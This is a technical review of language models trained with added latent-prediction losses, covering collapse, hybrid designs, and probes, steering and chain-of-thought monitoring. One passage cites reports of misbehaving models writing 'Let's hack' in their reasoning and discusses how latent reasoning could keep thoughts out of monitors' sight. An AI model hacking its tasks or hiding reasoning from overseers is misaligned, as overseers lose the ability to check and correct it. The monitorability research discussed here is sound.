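# Language Models with Added Latent-Prediction Losses, and Whether Their Claimed Safety Advantages Survive

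## Predicting tokens, predicting hidden states, and the safety advantage that is claimed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it mainly to predict the next token from the text so far, over trillions of tokens. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers also trained their models to predict hidden representations, which are vectors of numbers that a network computes from text. Predicting these vectors, instead of the text or alongside it, is called latent prediction. A hybrid is a model that is trained on both kinds of prediction and generates tokens.

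Latent prediction has been used for longer in images and video. The best-known form there is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. LeCun says the systems he wants to build around JEPAs would be controllable and safe by design. The hybrids take only the training loss from his proposal and add it to an otherwise ordinary language model. Most of the papers on them report accuracy or speed, and a gain in accuracy does not show whether a hybrid is also easier to inspect or control.

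### Next-token training

The textbook chapter *Transformers* uses the example "Thanks for all the", which continues with "fish". A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, turns each of the four words into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "the" comes to depend on all four words. The last layer's output vector at position $t$ is called the hidden state, $h_t$. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each of its hidden states has 16,384 components.

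The output head, also called the unembedding, turns this vector into a prediction. It multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix and so gives one score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3.1. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into probabilities. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

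$$L_{\text{token}} = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

If the model gave "fish" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. During training, the model makes predictions at every position in the sentence at once, including "for" after "Thanks" and "fish" after "the". To generate text, the model draws a token from its distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) begins its survey of competing methods with this factorisation.

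The target here is one token out of 128,000. "Thanks for all the help" is also good English, but on this sentence the loss penalises any probability the model gave to "help". The error evens out over a large corpus, but the model learns rather little from each example, which is one motive for adding a vector as a target. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the next hidden state determines the model's whole distribution over the token after next, so a model that has to match that state gets graded feedback on every token in the vocabulary.

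### Predicting a representation

Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, lays out the general template. Take two related pieces of data, $x$, which the network sees, and $y$, which it does not. An encoder turns $x$ into a vector $s_x$. A target encoder, which may share its weights with the encoder, turns $y$ into $s_y$. A predictor takes $s_x$ and outputs a guess $\hat{s}_y$, and training minimises the distance between guess and target:

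$$L_{\text{latent}} = D(\hat{s}_y, s_y)$$

Litman gives the example of a photograph that shows a car's hood but not its wheels. The predictor can get the encoding of the wheels right only if the encoding of the hood already indicates that the object is a car. Random texture on the hood doesn't help with this prediction, so training does not push the encoder to keep it.

With text, the designer must choose what counts as $x$ and $y$. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, pair an English description with code that implements it, and encode each as the hidden state at its last token. Teoh and colleagues use a single text. In the running example, their predictor takes the hidden state after "Thanks for all the" and the token "fish", and its target is the transformer's hidden state after all five words.

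For $D$, most designs use either a squared error, $\lVert \hat{s}_y - s_y \rVert^2$, or a cosine loss, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Hong (2026) notes in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that for vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 1 - \langle u, v \rangle$, so both losses have the same minimum. They differ for vectors of other lengths because the cosine ignores length. Neither loss scores words directly, and a network trained on $L_{\text{latent}}$ alone cannot produce text without an added output head.

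### Collapse and its remedies

This loss has a trivial solution, called collapse. If both encoders output the same constant vector for every input and the predictor copies its input, the distance is zero but the representation carries no information about the input. *JEPA for RL* (2025), which applies the method to reinforcement learning, gives a practical symptom: the variance of the embeddings across a batch of examples falls below $10^{-7}$.

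A common remedy is the stop-gradient. Without it, the optimiser can shrink the distance from both ends, by improving the prediction or by moving the target toward the prediction, and the second route leads easily to a constant. A stop-gradient treats $s_y$ as a fixed number when the gradients are computed, so only the prediction moves. Many JEPAs combine it with a slowly updated target encoder. As *BiJEPA* (2026) describes the procedure, no gradient reaches the target encoder at all. Its weights $\bar\theta$ follow the weights $\theta$ of the trained encoder as an exponential moving average (EMA):

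$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, the copy moves one hundredth of the way toward the trained encoder at every step, so the predictor's target changes slowly and cannot quickly shift toward the predictions.

Neither device removes the trivial solution, since a constant encoder would still have a loss of zero, but both change where training goes. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses this by studying training close to the collapsed point. For each direction in which the representations could start to differ, it compares a drive that increases the difference with a decay that shrinks it. Directions grow where the drive is stronger, and the number of growing directions tracks how many independent dimensions the representation can end up with. The moving average and the size of the predictor's weights both change the ratio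 of drive to decay. The theory covers early training, uses a linear approximation, and was tested on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data, which is quite different from a language model.

A variance penalty works differently, because it makes the constant solution score badly. *JEPA for RL* adds the term

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}(s_x)_i\right)$$

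where $d$ is the number of components and the variance runs over the batch. A constant encoder earns nothing from this term, while a spread-out one earns up to 1. The cap is there because the optimiser could otherwise lower the loss forever by stretching the vectors. An average over components can hide a partial collapse, though: one component that varies wildly would satisfy it while all the others stay flat. The method VICReg penalises lost variance feature by feature, and penalises correlation between features too. A more recent one, SIGReg, pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in every direction. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), SIGReg makes the moving average unnecessary.

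A hybrid's token loss also guards against collapse. Hong proves how much collapse would raise that loss. If every hidden state is the same vector, the output head produces the same distribution after every prompt, and the best it can do is to give each token its overall frequency in the corpus. "Fish" would be as likely after "Thanks for all the" as after "The capital of France is". The latent loss would be zero, but the token loss could exceed its optimum by nearly the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Teoh and colleagues remark in a footnote that next-token prediction already guards against collapse, but they keep the stop-gradient because their models did better with it. The token loss presumably protects only information that the next token depends on, and gives the model no reason to preserve anything else in the final-layer hidden state.

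### The hybrid loss

The general form is a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda L_{\text{latent}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the latent loss counts relative to the token loss. With $\lambda = 2$, a change that lowers the latent loss by 0.1 reduces the total loss as long as it raises the token loss by less than 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary training. At very large values, training makes the model's vectors more predictable but its text less fluent. Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across papers that measure the latent loss on different scales. A cosine loss lies between 0 and 2, whereas a squared error summed over thousands of components can be any size. Researchers mostly set $\lambda$ by trial. Huang and colleagues, for example, tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Some designs split the latent loss into several terms, each with its own weight. *Relational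 Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which reuses the method of Teoh and colleagues, gives weight 1.0 to the error in the hidden state and 0.5 to the mismatch between the token distributions produced by the true and predicted states.

Adding a latent-prediction loss can change a model's hidden states considerably with almost no change in the token loss, the number developers usually watch. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to turn English descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). When they trained on the token loss alone and only recorded the latent loss, the latent loss stayed flat, so learning to predict tokens did not by itself make the hidden states more predictable. When they trained on both, the latent loss fell and the token loss followed practically the same curve as before. This evidence comes from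 one small model on one synthetic dataset.

### What stays in the finished model

What happens to the predictor after training matters more for safety than the choice of distance or weight, but the formula does not specify it.

Developers use a training-only latent path to shape the model's weights, then discard it. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* states that its auxiliary model is removed after training, leaving an unmodified transformer that generates text in the standard way. LLM-JEPA also adds computation only during training. The finished hybrid has the same parts as any other language model and differs only in the values of its weights.

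In a run-time latent path, the latent-prediction module still helps compute the output after training. The model in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) has a module that predicts "concepts", and it fuses these predictions with the token representation it uses to predict the next token. Its training loss has the same weighted form as the others, with a coefficient $\alpha$ on concept prediction and $\beta$ on a codebook of concept vectors. But deleting the module from the trained model removes an input that the output head relies on.

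Deleting the part and seeing whether the text changes is a good general test, and it settles a borderline case. Teoh and colleagues can discard their predictor, or keep it to draft several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in parallel. Drafting this way makes generation up to 3.3 times faster. As long as the main model verifies every draft, deleting the predictor only slows generation, because the transformer determines the words either way. The path therefore still counts as training-only for the purposes of oversight.

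A run-time path also needs its own measurements, at least when the model takes several latent steps in a row without writing anything. Hong distinguishes between the error of a single step from the true hidden state and the error that builds up when the predictor runs on its own outputs. In a simple example where each state is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the best possible predictor has an error of 1 after one step, about 4.3 after eight and about 5.1 after sixteen. If the factor is 1 instead of 0.9, the error after eight steps is eight times the error after one. The drift can also lie entirely in directions that don't affect the output head's predictions. Next-token prediction from the true text then stays perfect, so the token loss doesn't detect the drift.

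### What an outsider can read and change

It is easy to call a model "transparent" or "controllable", so it helps to tie these words to things a person can do. Inspectability is how reliably an outsider can use a model's internals or written reasoning to tell what it is computing. Inspection relies mainly on three tools.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a hidden state. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many texts, label each text with the fact of interest (say, whether the speaker is being sarcastic), fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's components to the labels, and test it on new texts. Wyatt and colleagues cite work on GPT-J-6B, an older open model, in which linear probes on the middle layers recovered tokens two or three places ahead. Plain next-token training evidently leaves some information about later tokens in the hidden states,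 and a hybrid has to beat that baseline. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

The logit lens has no parameters to fit. The investigator takes a vector from a middle layer, multiplies it by the output head as if it were the final hidden state, and looks at which tokens score highest. After "Thanks for all the", "fish" might already be the top token halfway through the layers. The *Transformers* chapter warns that this does not always work, because the model was not trained to make its middle-layer vectors readable by the output head.

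Both tools depend on the coordinates used for the hidden states, and Hong's result is a reason to be careful with claims about tidier representations. Multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix $G$ and the output head by $G^{-1}$ leaves every token probability unchanged. A linear probe can compensate in the same way. So a training term that only rotates or rescales the hidden states may produce tidier plots without changing what the model predicts or what a refitted probe can find.

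The remaining tool is reading the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer, which a person or another program can check. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models have often stated their intentions there explicitly, for example by writing "Let's hack". The paper also gives a structural reason to expect useful content. Within a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through a token that the model writes. Long chains of serial reasoning therefore have to pass through the text at some point, though the text can still be incomplete or misleading.

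Controllability is how reliably an outsider can set or limit what a model does through an identified internal variable or cost function. The usual tool is steering, which adds a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden states while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + av$ for some strength $a$. One way to find $v$ is to subtract the average hidden state over rude texts from the average over polite ones. Steering at the last layer achieves little, because the output head is linear and the addition only changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt. People mostly steer in the middle layers, where later layers still process the change. Steering counts as control to the extent that it produces the intended behaviour on new prompts and leaves other behaviour unchanged.

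### Why expectations differ

The optimistic case rests on abstraction and planning. An encoder that keeps only what is predictable should drop surface noise, and what remains might be easier to read. LeCun himself gives a reason to discount this argument for text. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says that predicting every detail is not much of a problem in language, where the number of possible words is finite, and that the real trouble starts with video. The planning argument appears in LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, which promised systems that are "steerable and safe", and in the slides of LeCun (2025), where he calls for safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". AMI Labs, which he chairs, describes models that predict the consequences of actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails", in effect searching for the action sequence with the lowest explicit cost.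 Adding a latent term to the training loss does not by itself provide such a planner.

In the pessimistic case, less of the computation will pass through words. Korbak and colleagues warn that models using latent reasoning, in which intermediate steps are carried out as vectors, might not need to verbalise any of their thoughts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists latent reasoning as a threat to the condition that models write out a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable, depending on the task and the monitor. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether hybrid approaches could keep some of the reasoning visible.

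This worry applies most directly to run-time paths, because a model with a training-only path still has to route long reasoning through its tokens. A weaker version applies to both kinds of path. Korbak and colleagues note that as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to reason in writing. A latent loss is meant to make each hidden state carry more information about what comes later. If it succeeds, it could also reduce the need for written reasoning, even after the predictor is removed.

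## A text model trained on latent prediction alone

All the hybrids keep the token loss, and a model trained without one helps show why. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) applied the recipe of I-JEPA, a 2023 model that learns from images by predicting the representations of hidden regions, to sentences with no token loss. Their text encoder, T-JEPA, collapsed. They conclude that this kind of latent prediction doesn't suit language, and that hybrids succeed because a loss on tokens anchors them. The collapse is clear, but the explanation is less certain, and a text encoder from 2022 contradicts its strongest version.

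### T-JEPA's design and scores

T-JEPA hides one to five spans of a sentence, each one to five tokens long. The context encoder processes the remaining tokens, and the moving-average target encoder processes the full sentence. The predictor uses the context encoding and the position of each hidden token to predict the target encoder's vector for that token, and the training loss is the squared error. Only the stop-gradient and the moving average protect against collapse.

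For the main comparison, Dinh and Vo trained an encoder the size of BERT-base on 3 million English sentences from the web. BERT is Google's 2018 text encoder, which learns by guessing masked words with a cross-entropy loss. They also trained BERT itself on the same sentences, as well as encoders using three methods from computer vision that make the encodings of two corrupted copies of a sentence match. They then froze every encoder and used its vectors for classification and search.

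| Training method | Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | Inference between sentences (SNLI), accuracy | Search (FEVER), ranking score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words | 81.9 | 59.7 | 14.4 |
| Barlow Twins, masked copies | 64.3 | 45.6 | 0 |
| BYOL, copies with replaced words | 61.8 | 44.0 | 0 |
| BYOL, masked copies | 50.2 | 34.3 | 0 |
| T-JEPA | 50.0 | 33.3 | 0 |

T-JEPA is at chance on both classification tasks. Its F1 score of 66.7 on film reviews is exactly what a classifier gets by calling every review positive. Every method without a token loss scored zero on search, so T-JEPA's zeros there are little evidence about T-JEPA in particular. The two BYOL rows are more informative. BYOL failed only with masking, which forces the model to cope with missing words, whereas replacing a few words leaves the sentence mostly intact. Dinh and Vo take this as a sign that the ambiguity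 of the gaps causes the problem.

### The averaging problem

They say text violates conditional concentration, the condition that, given the visible context and the position of the gap, the plausible target vectors lie close to a single meaningful point. A hidden patch in the middle of a dog's flank almost certainly shows more fur, but a gap in a sentence can often be filled well in several ways with quite different meanings.

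Take "She drinks her coffee ___ sugar", and suppose that "with" and "without" are equally likely and have the target vectors $+v$ and $-v$. If the predictor outputs $z$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - v\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z + v\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

The minimum is at $z = 0$, which is neither word's vector. A model trained with cross-entropy instead gives "with" some probability $p$. Its expected loss, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$, is lowest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so its best prediction gives each word a probability of one half.

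This is the core of Dinh and Vo's account. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the plausible targets, which they call a centroid. They also prove that if $m$ fillers each have probability at least $\alpha$ and their vectors lie at least $\Delta$ apart, the error cannot fall below $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 m(m-1)\Delta^2$. In the coffee example, $m = 2$, $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\Delta = 2\lVert v\rVert$, so the bound is $\lVert v\rVert^2$, which equals the loss at $z = 0$.

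In a second step that the toy example leaves out, Dinh and Vo argue that text encoders are driven toward collapse because the latent loss can go down when the encoder stops distinguishing "with" from "without". The lowest possible cross-entropy here is $\log 2$, or 0.69, however the model arranges its vectors, because it depends only on how often people write each word. The lowest possible latent loss, however, depends on the encoder. Halving $v$ cuts it to a quarter, and giving both words the same vector reduces it to zero.

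Averaging alone loses less information than the example suggests. The average there is uninformative only because the two vectors are opposites and cancel to zero. If "with" were $(1, 0)$ and "without" were $(0, 1)$, the best prediction would be $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which shows the odds of each word. In a space of a thousand dimensions, many plausible words can have vectors whose average still identifies the mixture. Most of the explanation therefore depends on the collapse step, which the stop-gradient complicates. The target encoder gets no gradients, so it can merge "with" and "without" only by copying the context encoder. The proofs show that a collapsed encoder would have a low loss, but not that training leads to one.

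The proofs also don't distinguish text from images as clearly as the argument requires. A constant encoder has zero loss on photographs too. The proposition that images avoid collapse assumes that the image targets keep varying, and text would also avoid collapse if its targets kept varying.

### What happened during training

To study the collapse during training, Dinh and Vo trained a larger T-JEPA, with 24 layers and 1,024 components per vector, on 100,000 sentences, and an I-JEPA on 100,000 images. Estimated predictability, or how much the context reveals about the target, stayed below 0.35 nats for text but rose steadily for images. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions over which the vectors spread, was about 4.7 on held-out text until step 9,340, then jumped before falling to 1.6. Because predictability levelled off before the collapse, Dinh and Vo infer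 that ambiguity caused it.

Their own repeat runs cast doubt on this order. In five further runs on different samples of sentences, the average cosine similarity between representations stayed near 1 for most of training, and the effective rank was close to its minimum for the first five epochs. From early on, these encoders mapped every input to nearly the same direction, which could itself explain why the context provided so little information about the target.

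The comparison of ambiguity is also flawed, because it produced the plausible targets differently for text and images. At step 9,340, these targets varied about twice as much for text as for images (0.0116 against 0.0059 on held-out data). Dinh and Vo filled each gap in the text with different words, but for images they added slight noise to the same picture. Adding noise never puts a different object behind the mask, so it probably understates how ambiguous images are.

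### Text encoders that learn without a token loss

*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) had already successfully trained a text encoder by latent prediction alone. A student network receives text with 15% of the tokens selected for masking, and a teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, receives the full text. The student predicts the teacher's vectors at the selected positions. To form each target, the method normalises each layer's vector to a standard scale, then averages the top ten of the teacher's twelve layers. In the coffee example, the normalisation would stop the encoder from shrinking $v$, but not from giving both words the same vector.

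Baevski and colleagues trained the data2vec encoder on books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. It averaged 82.7, against 82.5 for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT that they retrained in a similar setup. This is closer to a tie than a win, because data2vec's whole advantage comes from one task on grammaticality; without that task, it would trail by 85.6 to 86.2. Even a tie contradicts the claim that text encoders need a token loss. Masking spans of four tokens raised the average to 82.9. On Dinh and Vo's account, this should have lowered the score, because longer gaps have more possible fillers. *Efficient Self-supervised Learning with Contextualized Target Representations for Vision, Speech and Language* (2022) describes a faster successor that also matched the RoBERTa baseline.

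Dinh and Vo cite data2vec as a precursor but did not run it, and the two models were trained very differently. For data2vec, Baevski and colleagues raised the learning rate over 50,000 steps to a peak of 0.0002. The larger T-JEPA's learning rate was set to peak at 0.001, and training became unstable around the seventh of fifteen epochs, while the rate was still rising. In the benchmark comparison, the peak was only 0.0001, but the warm-up lasted just 100 steps. Baevski and colleagues list a high learning rate, a short warm-up and a teacher that follows the student too quickly among the usual causes of collapse. T-JEPA's failure may therefore owe as much to its training settings as to the nature of language. Running T-JEPA with data2vec's targets and schedule would help separate these two explanations.

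Dinh and Vo argue that SIGReg, a stronger guard against collapse that forces the vectors to spread evenly in all directions, would not be enough. SIGReg fixes the total variance of the targets but not how much of it the context can predict, so an encoder could satisfy it with targets that are entirely unpredictable from the context. They expect that T-JEPA with SIGReg would keep its vectors spread out and still do far worse than BERT, but they leave the experiment to future work.

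This objection considers SIGReg without the latent-prediction loss. Once the sum of the predictable and unpredictable parts is fixed, the lowest achievable prediction error can fall only if the predictable part grows, so the latent loss favors predictable features, which SIGReg alone does not. Whether those features are also the useful ones has to be tested. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders with SIGReg and no token loss. On a small set of captions, even their masked-span version agreed with a vision model about as closely as a model trained on next-token prediction did.

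### The case for a generative anchor

Dinh and Vo interpret the hybrids as support for their theory. They argue that the token loss handles ambiguity and keeps information about individual words in the representation, and the latent loss then adds structure. They point out that LLM-JEPA scored 0% when its designers removed the token loss. They also note that the designer of DLLM-JEPA, which adds a latent loss to a model that writes by filling in masked words, never removed the generative loss. *ER-JEPA* (2026), a later design built on LLM-JEPA, also keeps next-token prediction.

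The 0% score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test required the model to write out an answer. A model that was never trained to write such answers will fail however good its internal vectors are. If nobody has tried a variant, its absence from the list of successes is not evidence that it would fail.

A model that writes text needs an output head, although developers could train one afterwards on top of a finished encoder. This need is enough to explain why the proposals for language models are hybrids. Developers already have the token loss and need it for the output, so adding a latent term is a smaller step than replacing the token loss. Data2vec shows that a model can learn a useful representation of text without a token loss.

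### Adding latent prediction to masked words

Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, keeps the anchor and measures what a latent loss adds. One encoder learns two tasks from Wikipedia text. It guesses masked words, as BERT does, and it also feeds a predictor that must match a moving-average encoder's vectors for two hidden blocks of text. The total loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{latent}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{masked word}}$$

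where $L_{\text{latent}}$ is a cosine loss. The control is an encoder with the same architecture and compute budget that only guesses masked words.

Unusually, the optimiser also learns $\lambda$, so it can lower the total loss simply by shifting weight to the smaller term. The latent cosine loss never exceeds 2, while the masked-word loss of an untrained model with this vocabulary is about 10.3, so learning $\lambda$ favours the latent loss whether or not that helps the encoder. Training lasted only three epochs on a single GPU.

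Linear classifiers did about equally well on the two frozen encoders. The combined encoder scored 67.6% on film review sentiment, compared with 68.7% for the control, and 50.8% on inference between sentences, compared with 51.4%. Its F1 score on paraphrase detection was higher, at 63.1 compared with 59.8.

The two encoders differed more in their geometry. Boukhari's main measure is uniformity, which is 0 when all sentence vectors point in the same direction and would be $-4$ if they were all at right angles. When he averaged the token vectors of each film review, the combined encoder scored $-0.160$ and the control $-0.052$. Both sets of vectors are still tightly bunched. If all pairs were equally far apart, their cosines would be about 0.96 and 0.99, respectively.

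Other measures of spread depend on how the token vectors are combined into a sentence vector. Taking the maximum of each component gives the combined encoder a higher effective rank than the control on four of five datasets, while taking the mean gives it a lower one on all five. The gap in uniformity is widest under attention pooling, which takes a weighted average of the tokens. With that method, however, more than half of the combined encoder's variance on film reviews lies along a single direction, compared with about a quarter for the control. Much of the extra spread therefore lacks the rich, multidimensional structure that "uniform" suggests.

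Boukhari also trained linear probes to recover the most frequent token in each sentence. Under attention pooling, their accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower for the combined encoder than for the control (66.3% against 75.4% on film reviews, for example). Probes for the task labels, such as sentiment, scored within one point of the control on every dataset. He describes this as a better balance between meaning and wording, but the balance shifted almost entirely because the probes recovered less about the wording.

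## LLM-JEPA and Semantic Tube Prediction: latent losses in fine-tuning

LLM-JEPA, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, adds a latent loss to models that generate text, unlike Boukhari's encoder, which only reads it. It adds this loss mostly during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. Later designs change which vectors the latent loss compares, or combine it with other training signals. All of these designs use the latent path only during training, so any benefit for oversight must come through the finished model's weights. So far, these losses have changed the geometry of the hidden states much more consistently than they have improved the models' answers.

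### Two texts with one meaning

LLM-JEPA needs pairs of texts that express the same thing in different forms. In the main dataset, NL-RX-SYNTH, one text is an English description, such as "lines with a number or a character before a vowel", and the other is the matching regular expression. The model learns to write the expression token by token, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The latent loss also trains it to predict the expression's vector from the description's vector:

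$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda\,\bigl[1 - \cos\bigl(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{description})),\ \mathrm{Enc}(\text{expression})\bigr)\bigr]$$

Enc is the final-layer hidden state at a text's last token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the expression follows the description in one sequence, so the hidden state at the end of the expression depends on both texts. It would be a poor prediction target because it already contains information from the description. Huang and colleagues therefore run the pair through the model a second time, with an attention mask that lets tokens attend only within their own text and not to later tokens. This one extra pass produces two vectors, each of which depends on only one text.

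Huang and colleagues use the language model's own layers as the predictor, so there is no separate network to remove after training. They append $k$ special tokens to the description, with $k$ between 0 and 4, and use the hidden state at the last one as the prediction. With $k = 0$, the loss pulls the two texts' vectors toward the same direction.

According to the compute accounting in *DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026), gradients flow through both encodings, so either vector can move toward the other, and the token loss is the main protection against collapse. The pairing probably also reduces the ambiguity that Dinh and Vo blame for T-JEPA's failure, since a description nearly determines its expression.

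The second pass doubles the compute needed for training. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes and an LLM-JEPA step about as much as six. To reduce this, Huang and colleagues skip the latent loss on a random fraction $\alpha$ of the batches, which lowers the compute to $2 - \alpha$ times that of ordinary fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the overhead is 25%. They suggest raising $\lambda$ to compensate, so that $\lambda(1-\alpha)$ stays about constant. At the largest compute budget they compared, $\alpha = 0.75$ with $\lambda = 4$ gave 73.1% accuracy, against 64.0% with the latent loss on every batch. The finished model takes no extra compute to run.

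### Large gains on one task, small ones elsewhere

Huang and colleagues tested models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ran each experiment with five random seeds. The other tasks in the table are writing database queries (Spider), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answering factual questions (NQ-Open) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag).

| Model | Task | Token loss only, % correct | With latent loss, % correct |
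|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Regular expressions | 57.29 | 71.46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Regular expressions | 74.55 | 77.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Regular expressions | 33.65 | 43.12 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | Regular expressions | 12.07 | 25.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Regular expressions | 87.09 | 87.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Regular expressions | 87.26 | 87.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Spider | 47.52 | 50.55 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 32.36 | 36.36 |
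| Llama-3.2-1B | NQ-Open | 20.12 | 21.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HellaSwag | 69.40 | 70.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 44.32 | 45.00 |

The gains of about ten points all come from regular-expression tasks, in models that did badly on them after ordinary fine-tuning. OLMo-2-1B is about the same size as Llama-3.2-1B but reaches 87% without the latent loss, and adding the loss raises that by less than half a point. Much of the shortfall that the latent loss corrects in Llama is therefore not due to the model's size.

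The smallest gains may also be partly due to tuning. Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning, which favours the baseline. For LLM-JEPA, they then tried twenty combinations of $k$ and $\lambda$ and reported the best. On HellaSwag, the LLM-JEPA runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If twenty equally good settings varied independently by that much, the best would look about a point better than it really was. The reported gain is 1.1 points. Neighbouring settings usually gave similar results, so the true bias is probably smaller.

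The gain on regular expressions is too large for this explanation, and it appears at very different strengths of the latent loss. With $k = 0$, Llama-3.2-1B scored 70.4% at $\lambda = 1$ and 66.8% at $\lambda = 0.01$. Weakening the token loss lowered the score much more, to 45.8% at a tenth of its usual weight and 1.4% at a hundredth.

The choice of distance also mattered, though the test doesn't separate the effect of a distance's shape from that of its scale. With $\lambda$ and $k$ both set to 1, the mean squared error scored 70.6%, nearly as much as the cosine loss. The plain Euclidean distance, or $\ell_2$-norm, scored 2.2%, far below the baseline of 57.3%. Both measures are lowest when the vectors are equal, but their scales differ. For two vectors of 2,048 components that lie 32 apart, the Euclidean distance is 32 and the mean squared error is 0.5. The Euclidean distance's gradient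 is also 32 times larger, so at the same $\lambda$ the latent loss may have overwhelmed the token loss. InfoNCE, a loss that also pushes each description away from the other expressions in the batch, scored 34.4%. Predicting the description from the expression scored 65.7%, better than the baseline but worse than the usual direction.

Evidence from pretraining, the initial training on broad text, is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained a randomly initialised Llama on groups of five paraphrases, with each paraphrase predicting the vector of the next, and then fine-tuned it to classify review sentiment without the latent loss. Pretraining with the latent loss raised accuracy from 56.6% to 57.8% on two-way classification and from 26.5% to 27.2% on five-way. Both models were only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about pretraining at a useful scale.

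### Learning where to stop

In the regular-expression experiment where token training alone left the latent loss flat, ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.95% and LLM-JEPA scored 71.10%, although their token losses were almost the same. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the latent loss caused the difference, but this doesn't explain how two models can predict tokens about equally well and score 19 points apart.

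One possible explanation is that the scoring requires the whole expression to match the reference exactly. Suppose an expression has 20 tokens, and at the end the model gives a probability of 0.45 to stopping and 0.55 to continuing. If it always picks the likelier option, it continues and gets the answer wrong. Swapping the two probabilities makes the answer right but lowers the average token loss by only 0.01.

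The error counts in *ER-JEPA* suggest that many of the gains are of this kind. *ER-JEPA*, from a separate group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, reran the comparison on Llama-3.2-1B with equal training compute and reported 53.6% accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.8% for LLM-JEPA. The ordinary model made roughly 930 errors on 2,000 test questions, and about 720 of them were expressions that ran on too long. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of those 720 errors, but only 21% of the errors where the expression had the right length and the wrong content.

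Some of the overlong expressions still match the right strings. In a regular expression, `.*` matches any string of characters, so `.*.*` matches the same strings. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the ordinary model's only mistake is an extra `.*` at the end. That counts as a failure under exact matching, so part of the gain comes from learning the dataset's conventions.

Nam found a similar pattern when he added a latent loss to a different kind of model and trained it to write Python. Exact matches rose by 21.9 points in a single run, and 18.5 of those points came from answers that were previously correct except for trailing text. But better stopping can't explain all of the gains. When Huang and colleagues counted any Llama-3.1-8B answer that began with the reference expression as correct, the latent loss still raised the score from 35.8% to 63.6%. The 63.6% figure has a standard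 deviation of 16.8 points, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

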